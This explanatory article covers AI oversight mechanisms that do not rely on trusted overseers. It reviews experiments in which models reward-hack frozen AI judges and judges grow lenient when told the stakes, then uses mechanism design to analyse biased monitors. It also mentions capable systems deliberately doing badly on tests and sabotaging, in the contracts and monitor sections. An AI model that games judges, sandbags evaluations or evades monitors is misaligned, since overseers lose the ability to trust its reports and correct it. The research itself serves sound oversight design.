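# AI oversight that does not depend on competent or trusted overseers

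## Why the overseer can be the weak point

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does. It includes grading a model's answers during training, testing the model before release, monitoring it in use and auditing its developer's claims about it. The overseer can be a person, another AI system or an institution such as a testing laboratory. Most oversight methods assume that the overseer can tell good behaviour from bad and will report it honestly. Researchers in computer science and economics have been working on methods that rely on weaker assumptions, partly because AI systems now outperform many of the people who check them, and partly because other AI systems increasingly do the checking.

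### How a judgment becomes a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then shape its behaviour through further training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and an algorithm makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored well. When the correct answer is known independently, as in a maths exercise, a computer can score the model's answer by comparing it with that known answer, called the ground truth. A summary of a long document has no answer key, so a judge has to score it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the judges are people who say which answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a second language model reads the answer and rates it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate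 Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, see using one generation of model to judge the next as a natural way for AI development to proceed.

Testing relies on judges too. In a typical safety test, a model responds to a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge labels each response safe or unsafe. The judge's mistakes make the test results inaccurate, but they don't change the model as mistakes in training do.

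A judge's errors can spread during training because the training algorithm works from the score alone. Suppose a judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, and the model occasionally produces one by accident. The answer earns a high score, so the algorithm makes answers like it more frequent, and those score well too. After enough rounds, a flaw that once affected a few answers in a hundred may affect most of them, although the judge has not changed. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without any intention on the model's part as long as the flaw recurs.

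Flaws that do not recur are much less harmful. Suppose rater *i* gives an answer the score *q* + *b* + *eᵢ*, where *q* is the answer's true quality, *b* is an error that all the raters share and *eᵢ* is that rater's individual error. Averaging over *n* raters shrinks independent individual errors roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, but *b* stays the same size however many raters the developer hires. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats this shared, systematic error as a research problem in its own right. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda lists among its causes people's idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Limited attention is a particular worry when people audit an AI system's activity, because nearly everything they see is fine.

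The agenda assumes that the quality of each output is knowable in theory, and that the model knows more about the task than either the raters or any AI assistants helping them. Under those conditions, hiring better raters can improve oversight only to a limited extent. AISI therefore treats oversight as a mechanism design problem, which means choosing the rules under which fallible people and machines give their judgments.

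### What happened to eight AI judges

Measuring how far a judge's errors spread requires a task with an answer key that the judge never sees. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) used school mathematics. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). After a warm-up on 2,000 worked solutions, each model practised on 5,473 further problems, and its only reward was an AI judge's estimate of whether the final answer was correct. The judge read the problem and the proposed solution, and was not updated during training.

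Wang tested eight judges in twelve pairings. Seven of the eight were at least as large as the models they judged, so the results mostly don't come from weak judges overseeing stronger models. Before training, Wang set an acceptance threshold for each pairing at the score that 80 percent of correct answers reached. The table gives the share of *wrong* answers above that threshold, before training and over training steps 101 to 150.

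| Judge (parameters) | Wrong answers accepted from the 0.5B model | Wrong answers accepted from the 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 45% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 27% → 86% | 36% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 16% → 47% | 22% → 54% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 45% → 91% | 54% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 28% → 76% | not run |
| OLMo-2 (1B) | 43% → 99% | not run |
| OLMo-2 (7B) | 27% → 89% | not run |
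| Qwen3 (0.6B) | not run | 55% → 99% |

Even the best judge ended up passing about half of the wrong answers. One of those answers correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

The models did not get better at mathematics in the meantime. On 200 problems kept out of training, no pairing of model and judge raised average accuracy by as much as 4 percentage points at any checkpoint, and the 0.5B model fell from 33 percent correct to 2 percent under the smallest OLMo-2 judge. In Wang's control, where the answer key set the reward, the 1.5B model gained 5.4 points, so its lack of improvement under the judges was due to them. The 0.5B model showed no detectable gain even with the key, so its failure to improve under a judge is little evidence against the judges. But it finished at 32 percent with the key, compared with 2 percent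 under the smallest OLMo-2 judge.

Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start held up better at the end (a rank correlation of −0.69 over the twelve pairings, with a wide interval from −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone predicted this poorly, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters finished at 47, 76 and 89 percent with the same 0.5B model. The exact figures need some caution because, of 300 accepted "wrong" answers that were read, 17 were right, most of them in the pairing of the 1.5B model with the 7B Qwen judge. The experiment also covers only one task and one prompt, and the judges had to answer yes or no without reasoning first.

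These models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the percentages should not be carried over to larger ones, though the direction probably can be. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a much more capable model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the trained model soon passed that mark. In the plain version of the training, reward kept climbing while accuracy peaked and then fell, and this happened faster with an even weaker judge. (Their remedy is debate, in which a second player argues against the answer before the judge decides.) Kenton and colleagues could see the peak because they had the answer key. A developer without one would have seen only the rising reward and would not have known when to stop training.

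### Competence and good faith

An overseer is competent if it can tell good behaviour or correct answers from bad ones. The judges in these experiments could not, and nothing suggests that they were holding anything back. AISI gives the example of people who are asked to rate a model's code but cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

Good faith, as distinct from competence, is the willingness to report what one finds and follow the agreed procedure. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) came close to isolating a failure of good faith. Three AI judges labelled the same 1,520 responses safe or unsafe, with and without a sentence about how the scores would affect the model being tested. The judges were mostly more lenient with the sentence. In the largest shift, one judge's rate of "unsafe" labels on subtly harmful responses fell from 33.1 to 23.3 percent. A lack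 of ability cannot explain the difference, because the judge and the responses were the same in both conditions.

"Bad faith" may not be the right name for this. Gupta and colleagues suspect a trained disposition to avoid conflict, because the judges were also more lenient when high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users, which should have made a judge that weighed consequences stricter. The motive may not matter much for oversight. The verdict depended on something other than the response, and the one judge that wrote out its reasoning never mentioned the stakes in 4,560 judgments, so a supervisor reading that reasoning would not have noticed their influence.

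The two failures need different remedies. More training, better tools or a second opinion can help an overseer who lacks competence. But Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that further review catches mistakes a reviewer made through ordinary fallibility, not a type of failure that the reviewers do not understand. These measures do little about an overseer who sees the problem and keeps quiet. The usual tools for that are incentives, secret checks and rules that penalize silence.

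### Three places where trust sits

The judge or monitor is the most visible of the three parties that others have to trust. A monitor is an overseer that observes another agent and reports on it, or sets its rewards or permissions.

One weak point is the institution that runs the evaluation. It picks the test questions, holds the answers, decides which runs count and publishes the result. Even a flawless judge gives no protection if the institution discards the runs that went badly. Very often this institution is the developer. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, for instance, reports that, "based on our assessments", the company released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as an earlier model. Those assessments may be excellent, but an outsider who cannot repeat them has to take the company's word for it. Giving the job to a government does not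 solve the problem either, as the dispute over the US government's own AI testing centre shows.

The designer, who writes the rules, can also be the weak point. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person formally approves each automated decision, but which were not built to respect that person's judgment. The review is empty even if the reviewer is able and honest, because the fault lies in the rules. A designer can also announce good rules and then not follow them. Economic models usually rule this out by assuming that the designer is committed to whatever it announced.

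The same company can use its previous model to judge its new one, employ the staff who run the tests, and write the policy on what happens when a test goes badly. A proof that the judge's errors do no harm would not address problems with the staff or the policy.

### Cutting a cake

Designs that try to rely less on trust borrow their vocabulary from game theory, and an example about dividing a cake explains most of it. Maskin (2019), in *Introduction to mechanism design and implementation*, uses the old problem of a parent who wants to divide a cake between two children so that each believes they have at least half. Cutting it down the middle may fail, because the children may not see the cake as the parent does. So the parent has one child, Alice, cut the cake and lets the other, Bob, choose a piece.

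This procedure is a mechanism, a set of rules that fixes what the participants may report or do and what each receives as a result. The parent is its designer. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) describes the field as the "engineering" side of economics, since it starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules that would produce it. The designer lacks the information needed to pick the outcome directly, and the people who have that information want other things. Alice and Bob, for example, each want as much cake as possible and do not care about fairness.

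Suppose first that both children care only about size, and both know it. Alice cuts evenly, and Bob takes the larger piece if there is one. Either child would get less by changing plans alone, Alice by cutting unevenly and Bob by taking a smaller piece. A set of strategies is an equilibrium when nobody can gain by changing their strategy alone.

Alice's cut amounts to a report of where she thinks the middle lies, and Bob's choice to a report of which piece he prefers. A mechanism is incentive compatible when honest reporting is a best choice for each participant, given stated conditions. (A parent who asked the children how badly they wanted cake, and divided it according to the answers, would have a mechanism too, and would hear a good deal of exaggeration.)

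The words "given stated conditions" carry a lot of weight. Brânzei and Phillips (2026), in *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert*, recall an older example in which the cake is uniform except for a single cherry. Alice is indifferent to the cherry. Bob either likes or dislikes it, and Alice does not know which, but she has a prior: a probability distribution held before any reports arrive. (A common prior is one that all participants share.)

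An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the prior. Suppose the cherry adds the equivalent of 20 percent of the cake to a piece's value for Bob if he likes cherries and subtracts the same amount if he dislikes them, and Alice thinks there is a 70 percent chance that he likes them. She cuts the cake into two pieces, one with 41 percent of the cake and the cherry, and one with the other 59 percent. If Bob likes cherries, he takes the smaller piece, which is worth 41 + 20 = 61 percent to him, and Alice gets 59 percent. If he dislikes them, he takes the larger piece and she gets 41 percent. On average she gets 0.7 × 59 + 0.3 × 41 = 53.6 percent, more than the 50 percent she would get from an even cut.

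So an Alice who acts on her best guess about Bob's tastes will cut unevenly, and if she guesses wrong, she gets less than half and the parent's plan fails. An even cut secures her half of the cake whatever Bob's tastes are. This is a worst-case guarantee, meaning a result that holds under the least favourable circumstances the designer allows for. Robust mechanism design, the branch of economics behind several of the designs that follow, looks for rules with guarantees that don't depend on knowing what the participants believe and want.

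Brânzei and Phillips prove that if identical cakes keep arriving and Bob takes his favourite piece each time, an Alice limited to a fixed number of cuts can learn his tastes from his choices. Her average shortfall from the best possible exploiting cut then shrinks towards zero. A frozen judge that scores thousands of answers from the same model resembles Bob only loosely, but the resemblance is a reason to be careful with guarantees derived for a single round.

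### What the cake rule still assumes

Cut-and-choose does not require the parent to know the children's tastes or the children to be fair-minded. But Bob has to be able to tell which piece he prefers. If one of them is hollow under the icing, choosing last will not help him, so the rule makes up for a lack of goodwill but not a lack of competence. The parent also has to keep to the announced order, because Alice has no reason to cut evenly if she suspects that the parent will hand out the pieces after all.

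A trust assumption is whatever must be true of a participant for a scheme's guarantee to hold. Every scheme has some, so "works without trust" always means "works under a weaker trust assumption". For example, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, construct rules under which a monitor with unknown aims sets the rewards of a more capable AI system, and the system still takes the action the human wants, whatever the monitor's bias. This removes a large assumption about the monitor's motives, but it requires the monitor to be competent enough to observe how the AI system's aims differ from the human's, and the designer to carry out the rules as announced. The following sections examine what each design still assumes, and about whom.

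## Rules that work without knowing what participants believe or can do

Alice's uneven cut paid off only if she had guessed Bob's tastes correctly. By the 1980s, some economists had a similar complaint about their own auction theory, in which the best rule often depended on estimates that nobody running a real auction could make very precisely. The best-known version of the complaint is in Robert Wilson's *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* (1987), which objected that theorists treated too many things as common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The rules of an auction come close, since the auctioneer announces them to everyone. One bidder's estimate of what another will pay does not, yet theorists routinely assumed that the seller and all the bidders shared such estimates. Wilson expected the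 theory to improve through "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge" that an analysis needs.

Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, start from Wilson's passage and observe that mechanisms that were optimal in theory often turned out to be too complicated to use. Practitioners therefore argued for simpler mechanisms that were worse in theory, and researchers who sympathized with them tended to impose simplicity as an assumption. Bergemann and Morris wanted to know whether simple mechanisms would be optimal once the model included the designer's ignorance.

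### A reserve price and a wrong guess

A seller has one item that is worthless to her, and two bidders each know what it is worth to them. In a second-price auction, both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. Bidding one's true value is the best choice whatever the rival does, because a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not what the winner pays. A bidder who values the item at 0.6 but bids 0.7 changes the result only if the rival bids between those numbers, and then pays more than the item is worth to them. Bidding 0.5 changes the result only if the rival bids between 0.5 and 0.6, and then the bidder loses an item they could have bought for less than 0.6. Economists call honest bidding a dominant strategy here, and a bidder can follow it without knowing anything about the rival.

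The seller has more use for information. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other's. She receives the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. She can earn more by setting a reserve price, a minimum below which she refuses to sell. The best reserve price is 1/2. Half the time, exactly one bidder's value exceeds it, and she receives 1/2. A quarter of the time, both do, and she receives the lower value, which averages 2/3 in those cases. In the remaining quarter, she sells nothing. Her expected revenue is ½ × ½ + ¼ × ⅔ = 5/12, and no other rule earns more from these two bidders.

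If she has misjudged the market and the values lie between 0 and 1/2, no bid exceeds the reserve and she earns nothing. The plain auction, which requires no estimate from her, would have earned 1/6. If she had known the true distribution, she could have set the correct reserve of 1/4 and earned 5/24, only 1/24 more than the plain auction.

Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, found that one more bidder is worth more to the seller than knowing the distribution of bidders' values.

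| Auction | Revenue if values lie in [0, 1] | Revenue if values lie in [0, 1/2] |
|---|---|---|
| Two bidders, no reserve | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Two bidders, reserve of 1/2 | 5/12 | 0 |
| Three bidders, no reserve | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Their theorem shows that, for any number of bidders *n*, a plain auction with *n* + 1 bidders earns at least as much on average as the best possible mechanism with *n*. *The Bulow-Klemperer Theorem* (2025), a Brown University lecture note, gives a short proof. Suppose the seller runs the best possible auction among the first *n* bidders and, if the item goes unsold, gives it to the extra bidder for free. This procedure earns exactly what the best *n*-bidder auction earns, and the item always goes to someone. Among procedures that always give the item to someone, the plain second-price auction earns the most, so running it with all *n* + 1 bidders earns at least as much as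 the seller's procedure.

That last step requires the bidders' values to be independent draws from one distribution, and the distribution to be "regular", which roughly means that each additional sale would bring in less extra revenue than the one before. Bulow and Klemperer conclude that a seller will often do better to spend her resources on finding bidders than on gathering information and computing the ideal rule. The conditions behind this result limit how far it supports the analogous choice in oversight, which is to recruit one more independent judge instead of studying the judges one already has. The extra bidder has to be serious, meaning that he values the item at least as much as the seller does. If that is true only with probability *p*, the extra bidder is worth only a fraction *p* as much to her. The bidders also have to resemble each other. If one would pay a fortune and the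 others almost nothing, the plain auction sells for almost nothing, and a well-chosen reserve price would have earned the seller far more. The result can also fail if bidders agree in advance to keep their bids low, or if the auctioneer invents a second bid just below the winner's.

### Working for every belief

Each bidder in that auction knows what the item is worth to them, but participants often hold separate pieces of evidence about the same thing. For example, two companies, A and B, might each survey an oil field whose value to each company is its own estimate plus half of the other's. Under one possible rule, both report their estimates, the company with the higher report wins, and it pays one and a half times the loser's report. If A's estimate is 80 and B's is 60, and both report honestly, A pays 90 for a field worth 80 + 30 = 110 to it. The field is worth 60 + 40 = 100 to B, but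 B would have had to pay 120 to win. Neither company regrets its honest report, even after seeing the other's estimate.

Economists call such a rule ex post incentive compatible, meaning that honest reporting is a best choice for each participant, whatever private information the others turn out to have, as long as the others report honestly. If B exaggerates its estimate to 78, A still wins with an honest 80 but pays 117 for a field worth 110, and would have done better to understate its own estimate. Participants therefore don't need to know what others believe, but they still need the others to be honest. When participants know their own values, as in the second-price auction, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a best choice whatever the others report.

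A designer could replace the ex post condition with a weaker one, requiring only that honesty be best on average, given what each participant believes about the others. But a designer who does not know those beliefs needs this to hold for every set of beliefs the participants might have, including beliefs about one another's beliefs. In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris examine when requiring honesty to be best under all such beliefs is equivalent to the ex post condition.

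An ex post rule works for every belief, because what is best in each case is also best on average over the cases. The converse, that a rule that works for every belief must satisfy the ex post condition, is harder to show. Intuitively, a participant might be completely certain about the others' information, whatever that information is. A rule that works for all beliefs has to work for each such participant, and checking them one at a time amounts to checking the ex post condition. Bergemann and Morris prove the equivalence for a class of problems that includes two common ones. In one, the designer wants a single definite outcome for each combination of the participants' preferences and information. In the other, money is simply added to everyone's payoff and the designer can pay or charge any amount. Outside that class the equivalence can fail, for instance in some problems where the payments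 must sum to zero. The designer can then let the outcome vary somewhat with what participants believe, and a rule might work for all beliefs even though no ex post rule exists.

Where the equivalence holds, a designer who wants a rule that works for all beliefs gains nothing by asking participants what they believe about each other, which rules out some very profitable mechanisms.

### Bets on other people's reports

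Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, studied bidders who know things about each other that the seller does not. They found the exact conditions under which a well-chosen auction earns the seller as much as if she knew how much each bidder would pay. Under those conditions bidders keep none of the gain on average, whereas in a second-price auction they keep part of it because only they know their values.

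Side bets make this possible. In an invented example, two bidders each value an item at either 10 or 20, and each has an 80 percent chance of having the same value as the other. The winner pays the full value they reported, which would normally tempt everyone to report 10. But anyone who reports 10 must also accept a bet that pays 10 if the other bidder reports 10 and costs 40 if the other reports 20. For a bidder whose value is 10, the bet is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0 on average. For a bidder whose value is 20 but who reports 10, it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 40 = −30 on average, and underreporting saves at most 10 on the price. So both report honestly, and the seller takes the entire gain.

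The bet has to match the bidders' beliefs closely. A bidder with a value of 10 who thinks the chance of a match is 70 percent rather than 80 expects to lose 5 on the bet and stays away. If a bidder with a value of 20 has the same beliefs about the rival as a bidder with a value of 10, the bet is fair for both. The bidder with the higher value can then report 10 without expecting any loss on the bet, and full extraction fails. Bergemann and Morris credit Zvika Neeman with showing in 2004 how much full extraction depends on each bidder's beliefs revealing that bidder's valuation.

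Bergemann and colleagues revive the idea for AI agents. They show that if several agents hold sufficiently distinct beliefs about one another, a designer can bring about any outcome by scoring each agent's report about the others. This works because the designer can make an AI agent's rewards as large as necessary without spending money. They offer the result as a benchmark, in the spirit of Cremer and McLean, and suggest that it might motivate rules less sensitive to the fine details of beliefs. To use the scheme as it stands, a developer would need to know what AI systems believe about each other's aims and abilities, and it is hard to see how the developer could learn this.

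A designer whose information happens to be good does worse by giving up such schemes. The seller who refuses to set a reserve forgoes 1/12 if the values do lie between 0 and 1. Economists still argue about when that loss is worth accepting, and *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Brooks and Du, 2025) makes a case both for and against planning around the worst case. One of its tests is whether a mechanism is "portable", meaning that it still performs well in environments other than the one it was optimized for.

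### Paying someone whose options are unknown

A designer may also not know what the participants can *do*. For instance, a developer may know several ways a capable model could complete a task, but not all of them. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) analyses the same problem for an employer (the principal) and a worker (the agent). The agent chooses an action that the principal cannot see. The action takes effort *c* and leads to an output *y*, which the principal can see and which may depend partly on luck. The principal pays the agent *w*(*y*) and keeps *y* − *w*(*y*).

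The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions. There may be any number of others, and she has no idea how likely they are, so she judges each contract by the lowest average profit it could give her. Carroll assumes that output, the costs of actions, and payments to the agent are never negative. Economists call the restriction on payments limited liability, because it means the principal cannot fine the agent.

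Suppose the principal knows of one action the agent can take, which produces 100 and costs the agent 25, and she offers half of the output as pay. The known action would leave the agent with 50 − 25 = 25. Having extra options cannot make the agent worse off, so whichever action the agent chooses must leave at least 25 after costs. Costs are never negative, so the agent's average pay must also be at least 25, and because they split the output equally, the principal receives at least 25 on average too. She can be sure of this without knowing anything about the other actions. In the worst case, the agent discovers an effortless way to produce 50, which leaves the agent no worse off but halves the principal's profit from 50 to 25.

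For a general share α the same steps give a guarantee of

(1 − α)/α × (100α − 25).

A share of 40 percent guarantees 22.5, a share of 60 percent guarantees 23.3, and the best share is √(25/100), or 50 percent. In general, with a known output *y* and cost *c*, the best share is √(*c*/*y*) and the guarantee is (√*y* − √*c*)².

A principal who was certain that the agent had no other options would never give away half of the output. She could offer a bonus of 26 for reaching 100 and nothing otherwise, which covers the agent's cost with 1 to spare and leaves her with 74. But the agent may also have an effortless action that reaches 100 with 4 percent probability and otherwise produces nothing. That action earns the agent 0.04 × 26 = 1.04 on average, slightly more than the 1 from doing the work properly, so the agent chooses it and the principal's average profit falls to 0.04 × 74 = 2.96. In the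 worst case, her average profit is about 2.85.

The problem in this example is mostly that the bonus is too small. The agent gains only 1 from honest work, so it will drop that work for almost any alternative. A 26 percent share of output gives the same guarantee of 2.85, and a bonus of 50 for reaching 100 guarantees 25, as the half share does. The choice between a share and a bonus starts to matter when output is uncertain. If the known action produces either 50 or 150 with equal probability, its average is still 100 and a half share still guarantees 25. The best single bonus for reaching 150 is about 87, and it guarantees only 13.4, because the agent earns nothing from a result of 50 and so has less reason to stick with the known action.

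Carroll proves that no contract guarantees the principal more profit than the best linear one, which pays the agent a fixed share of output. The proof starts from an arbitrary contract and finds its worst case, the point where the agent is just willing to take an action that is bad for the principal. It then replaces the contract with a straight line through that point that pays the agent at least as much at every level of output, so the agent's assured payoff cannot fall. Along the line, the principal's profit rises with the agent's pay, so her guarantee cannot fall either. Removing any fixed payment from the line leaves a simple share of output and helps her further. The principal knows only how well off the agent can be, so she can guarantee her own profit only by tying it to the agent's pay.

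Carroll's theorem still holds when its extreme assumptions are relaxed so that the agent has at most one action that the principal did not foresee. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) presents it alongside a theorem by Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2019), in which linear contracts are also the robust choice but the principal's information consists of moments (summary statistics such as averages). Offering a menu of contracts for different kinds of agent does not improve the principal's guarantee, but choosing a contract at random does, a possibility that Carroll left open. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* shows that the gain can be arbitrarily large and that every contract in the best lottery is still linear.

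### Actions that do harm

In Carroll's model, the worst an agent can do is produce nothing. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* agenda objects that the result leaves out actions that could severely harm the principal, such as corporate sabotage, and that analyses of AI should include them.

The theorem still holds if there is a limit to the harm the agent can do. Carroll points out that setting the lowest output at zero is only a convention, and that with a different minimum the best contract pays the agent a share of everything above that minimum. If the agent in the example can cause a loss of up to *L*, the principal's guarantee becomes 125 − 10√(100 + *L*). At *L* = 44, she should pay five twelfths of whatever the agent produces above −44. The agent then gets 60 for an output of 100 and more than 18 for an output of zero, which is in effect a payment for not doing damage, and her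 guarantee is down to 5. The guarantee reaches zero at *L* = 56.25, little more than half of what the agent would normally produce, and beyond that point even the best contract can leave her with a loss.

So far the agent gains nothing from sabotage itself. If some undesirable action gives the agent a private benefit worth 11, the largest loss the principal can tolerate falls from 56 to about 28. Carroll says the model does not suit cases where the private benefits of bad actions could be very large, such as when an agent might steal the entire output. An AI system with aims of its own could be another such case.

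An old remedy, when the agent is a wealthy human, is to sell them the business. The agent pays 75 in advance and keeps all the output, so the agent bears the loss from any sabotage. Limited liability rules this out, and an AI system has no savings to lose. In training, however, a developer can raise the reward at no cost, unlike an employer. If the agent in the example receives a reward of α for each unit of output, it will never choose an action whose average output is below 100 − 25/α. By increasing α, the developer can bring this minimum as close to 100 as desired, whatever destructive options the agent has.

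This works only if the measured output is what the developer cares about and the agent cares about the reward. Carroll's principal sees the true output, but the judges in Wang's experiment saw answers that only looked right, so a reward proportional to their scores would have guaranteed high scores but not correct answers. Harm that stays hidden until after training does not reduce the measured output, so no choice of α deters it.

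AISI therefore asks which mechanism is best when lowering the probability of harm also makes the model less useful. Bergemann and colleagues, whose work AISI funded, partly answer this by letting the designer forbid actions. In one of their examples, a developer tests an AI system and then decides what to permit, knowing that a capable system can deliberately do badly on the test. If more capable systems also have aims closer to the developer's, she can do as well as if she knew each system's abilities and aims. If more capable systems have worse aims, the test is useless to her, and her best option is to permit the same set of actions for all systems. But the framework requires a complete list of the actions any system might take and a probability distribution over the kinds of system she might face. The developer can use it to weigh the risk of a kind of sabotage that is on the list, whereas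 Carroll's principal was protecting herself against actions she had never thought of.

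## A monitor whose own aims are unknown

A developer who sets an AI system's rewards herself needs some idea of how its aims differ from hers. Another AI system may be better able to find this out, for instance by reading the first system's written reasoning, but it may have aims of its own. Bergemann and colleagues ask how much power such a monitor should have over a stronger system. They construct rules under which the monitor's aims don't affect the outcome, as long as those aims are within a known distance of the developer's.

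### The model

In an invented example, a company's treasurer uses an AI system, the actor, to buy foreign currency every morning. The amount the company needs, called the state θ, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 million euros. The actor can work out θ, but the treasurer cannot. The actor then buys an amount *a* (or sells, if *a* is negative). The treasurer's loss is (*a* − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

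The actor would like to buy θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias, and its loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)². If *b* is 0.3 and nobody intervenes, the actor buys 0.3 million too much every day and the treasurer loses 0.09. The monitor is a weaker AI system that would like the actor to buy θ + *w*, so its loss is (*a* − θ − *w*)². The monitor cannot work out θ, but unlike the treasurer, it observes *b* exactly.

The treasurer first decides what the monitor may do. The monitor then observes *b* and uses its power. Finally, the actor sees the monitor's decision, learns θ and acts. Rewards matter to the actor, but the treasurer loses nothing when the actor receives them, as in training.

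### Approval, limits or rewards

If the monitor can approve or reject, it either lets the actor buy whatever it likes or makes the company buy 0.5, the best fixed amount for someone who does not know θ. The fixed amount gives the treasurer an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. In some existing safety schemes, a trusted weaker model similarly chooses between a stronger model's output and a safe fallback.

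A monitor with *w* = 0.1 approves if the actor is unbiased, and the treasurer then loses nothing. It also approves if *b* is 0.3, although the treasurer would be slightly better off with the fixed amount. By the monitor's standards, the actor in that case buys only 0.2 too much, a loss of 0.04, compared with a loss of 0.093 from the fixed amount.

A monitor that sets limits chooses which amounts the actor may buy. When *b* is 0.3, this monitor imposes a cap of 0.9. The actor still buys 0.3 too much when θ is below 0.6, but it buys 0.9 when θ is higher, and the treasurer's loss falls to 0.063. The same monitor also interferes with an unbiased actor. Because it is biased toward holding slightly more currency, it imposes a minimum purchase of 0.2, which raises the treasurer's loss by 0.003.

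A monitor that sets rewards can shift every purchase. If it charges the actor 2*k* for each million bought, the actor maximizes −(*a* − θ − *b*)² − 2*ka* by choosing *a* = θ + *b* − *k*. The monitor picks *k* = *b* − *w*, so the actor buys θ + *w*, the amount the monitor wants. The treasurer loses *w*², or 0.01, whatever the actor's bias.

| Power of a monitor with *w* = 0.1 | Treasurer's loss if *b* = 0 | Treasurer's loss if *b* = 0.3 |
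|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.09 |
| Set limits | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set rewards | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Giving the monitor more power never hurts the monitor, but it can hurt the treasurer. If the actor has a bias of 0.3 with probability *p* and no bias otherwise, the treasurer's average loss is 0.09*p* under approval, 0.0027 + 0.0607*p* under limits and 0.01 under rewards. Approval is therefore best when *p* is below about 9 percent, limits between 9 and 12 percent, and rewards above that. The larger the monitor's bias *w*, the less power the treasurer should give it. With *p* fixed at 5 percent, she should let the monitor set rewards if *w* is below about 0.058, only set limits if *w* is between 0.058 and 0.083, and only approve or reject if *w* is larger.

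The treasurer could also do without the monitor and restrict the actor herself. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, when biases are modest and never negative, no set of permissions for an actor of unknown bias does better than a single cap, placed at 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. With a 10 percent chance that *b* is 0.3, the cap is 0.905 and her average loss is 0.0066, compared with 0.0090 under approval, 0.0087 under limits and 0.0100 under rewards. In this example, her own cap does better than approval and limits whenever there is any chance of bias, and better than rewards until that chance reaches about 15 percent. So a monitor with a bias of 0.1 is worth having only if it sets rewards and the chance that the actor is biased is above that level. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) also have the designer restrict an AI of unknown alignment directly, by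 limiting how often it may choose a treatment and how informative its inputs are.

### A menu of reward schedules

A monitor that can choose any rewards uses its knowledge of *b* to get the outcome it wants. The treasurer can still benefit from that knowledge if she writes the reward schedules herself and lets the monitor choose only among them. She writes one schedule for each bias the actor might have, so by choosing a schedule the monitor reports a bias, truthfully or not. The monitor gets no reward in this model, so the treasurer can influence its report only through what the actor will do under each schedule.

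Suppose the actor's bias could be any number from 0 to 0.5, and the treasurer knows only that the monitor's bias is at most 0.17 in either direction. If the monitor reports a bias of *r*, the actor faces the following schedule:

- For purchases between 0 and 1, it pays a charge of 2*r* per million.
- It may also buy 1.8 million or sell 0.8 million, both far from anything the company needs. The same charge applies (as a payment to the actor when it sells), and the actor receives a bonus of 0.64 for either of these extreme actions.
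- It may not buy or sell any other amount.

If the report is honest, the charge cancels the actor's bias, and the actor behaves as if it wanted to buy θ. The bonus doesn't change this. Since θ is never above 1, buying 1.8 would miss θ by at least 0.8 and lower the actor's payoff by at least 0.8² = 0.64, which is the whole bonus. The same holds for selling 0.8. The actor therefore buys exactly θ, and the treasurer loses nothing.

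Without the extreme actions, the monitor would not report honestly. With *w* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, it would report 0.2. The charge would be slightly too small, so the actor would buy θ + 0.1, the amount the monitor prefers, up to a maximum of 1.

The option to buy 1.8 makes this lie worse for the monitor than an honest report. After a report of 0.2, the actor behaves as if it wanted to buy θ + 0.1. Whenever θ is above 0.9, it wants more than 1, so 1.8 is less than 0.8 away and the bonus more than makes up for the distance. The actor therefore buys 1.8 on one morning in ten. The monitor gets its ideal purchase on the other nine, but the extreme purchases are so far from what it wants that its average loss is 0.056, compared with 0.01 for an honest report. Overstating the bias hurts the monitor in the same way, because the actor then sells 0.8 when the company needs very little.

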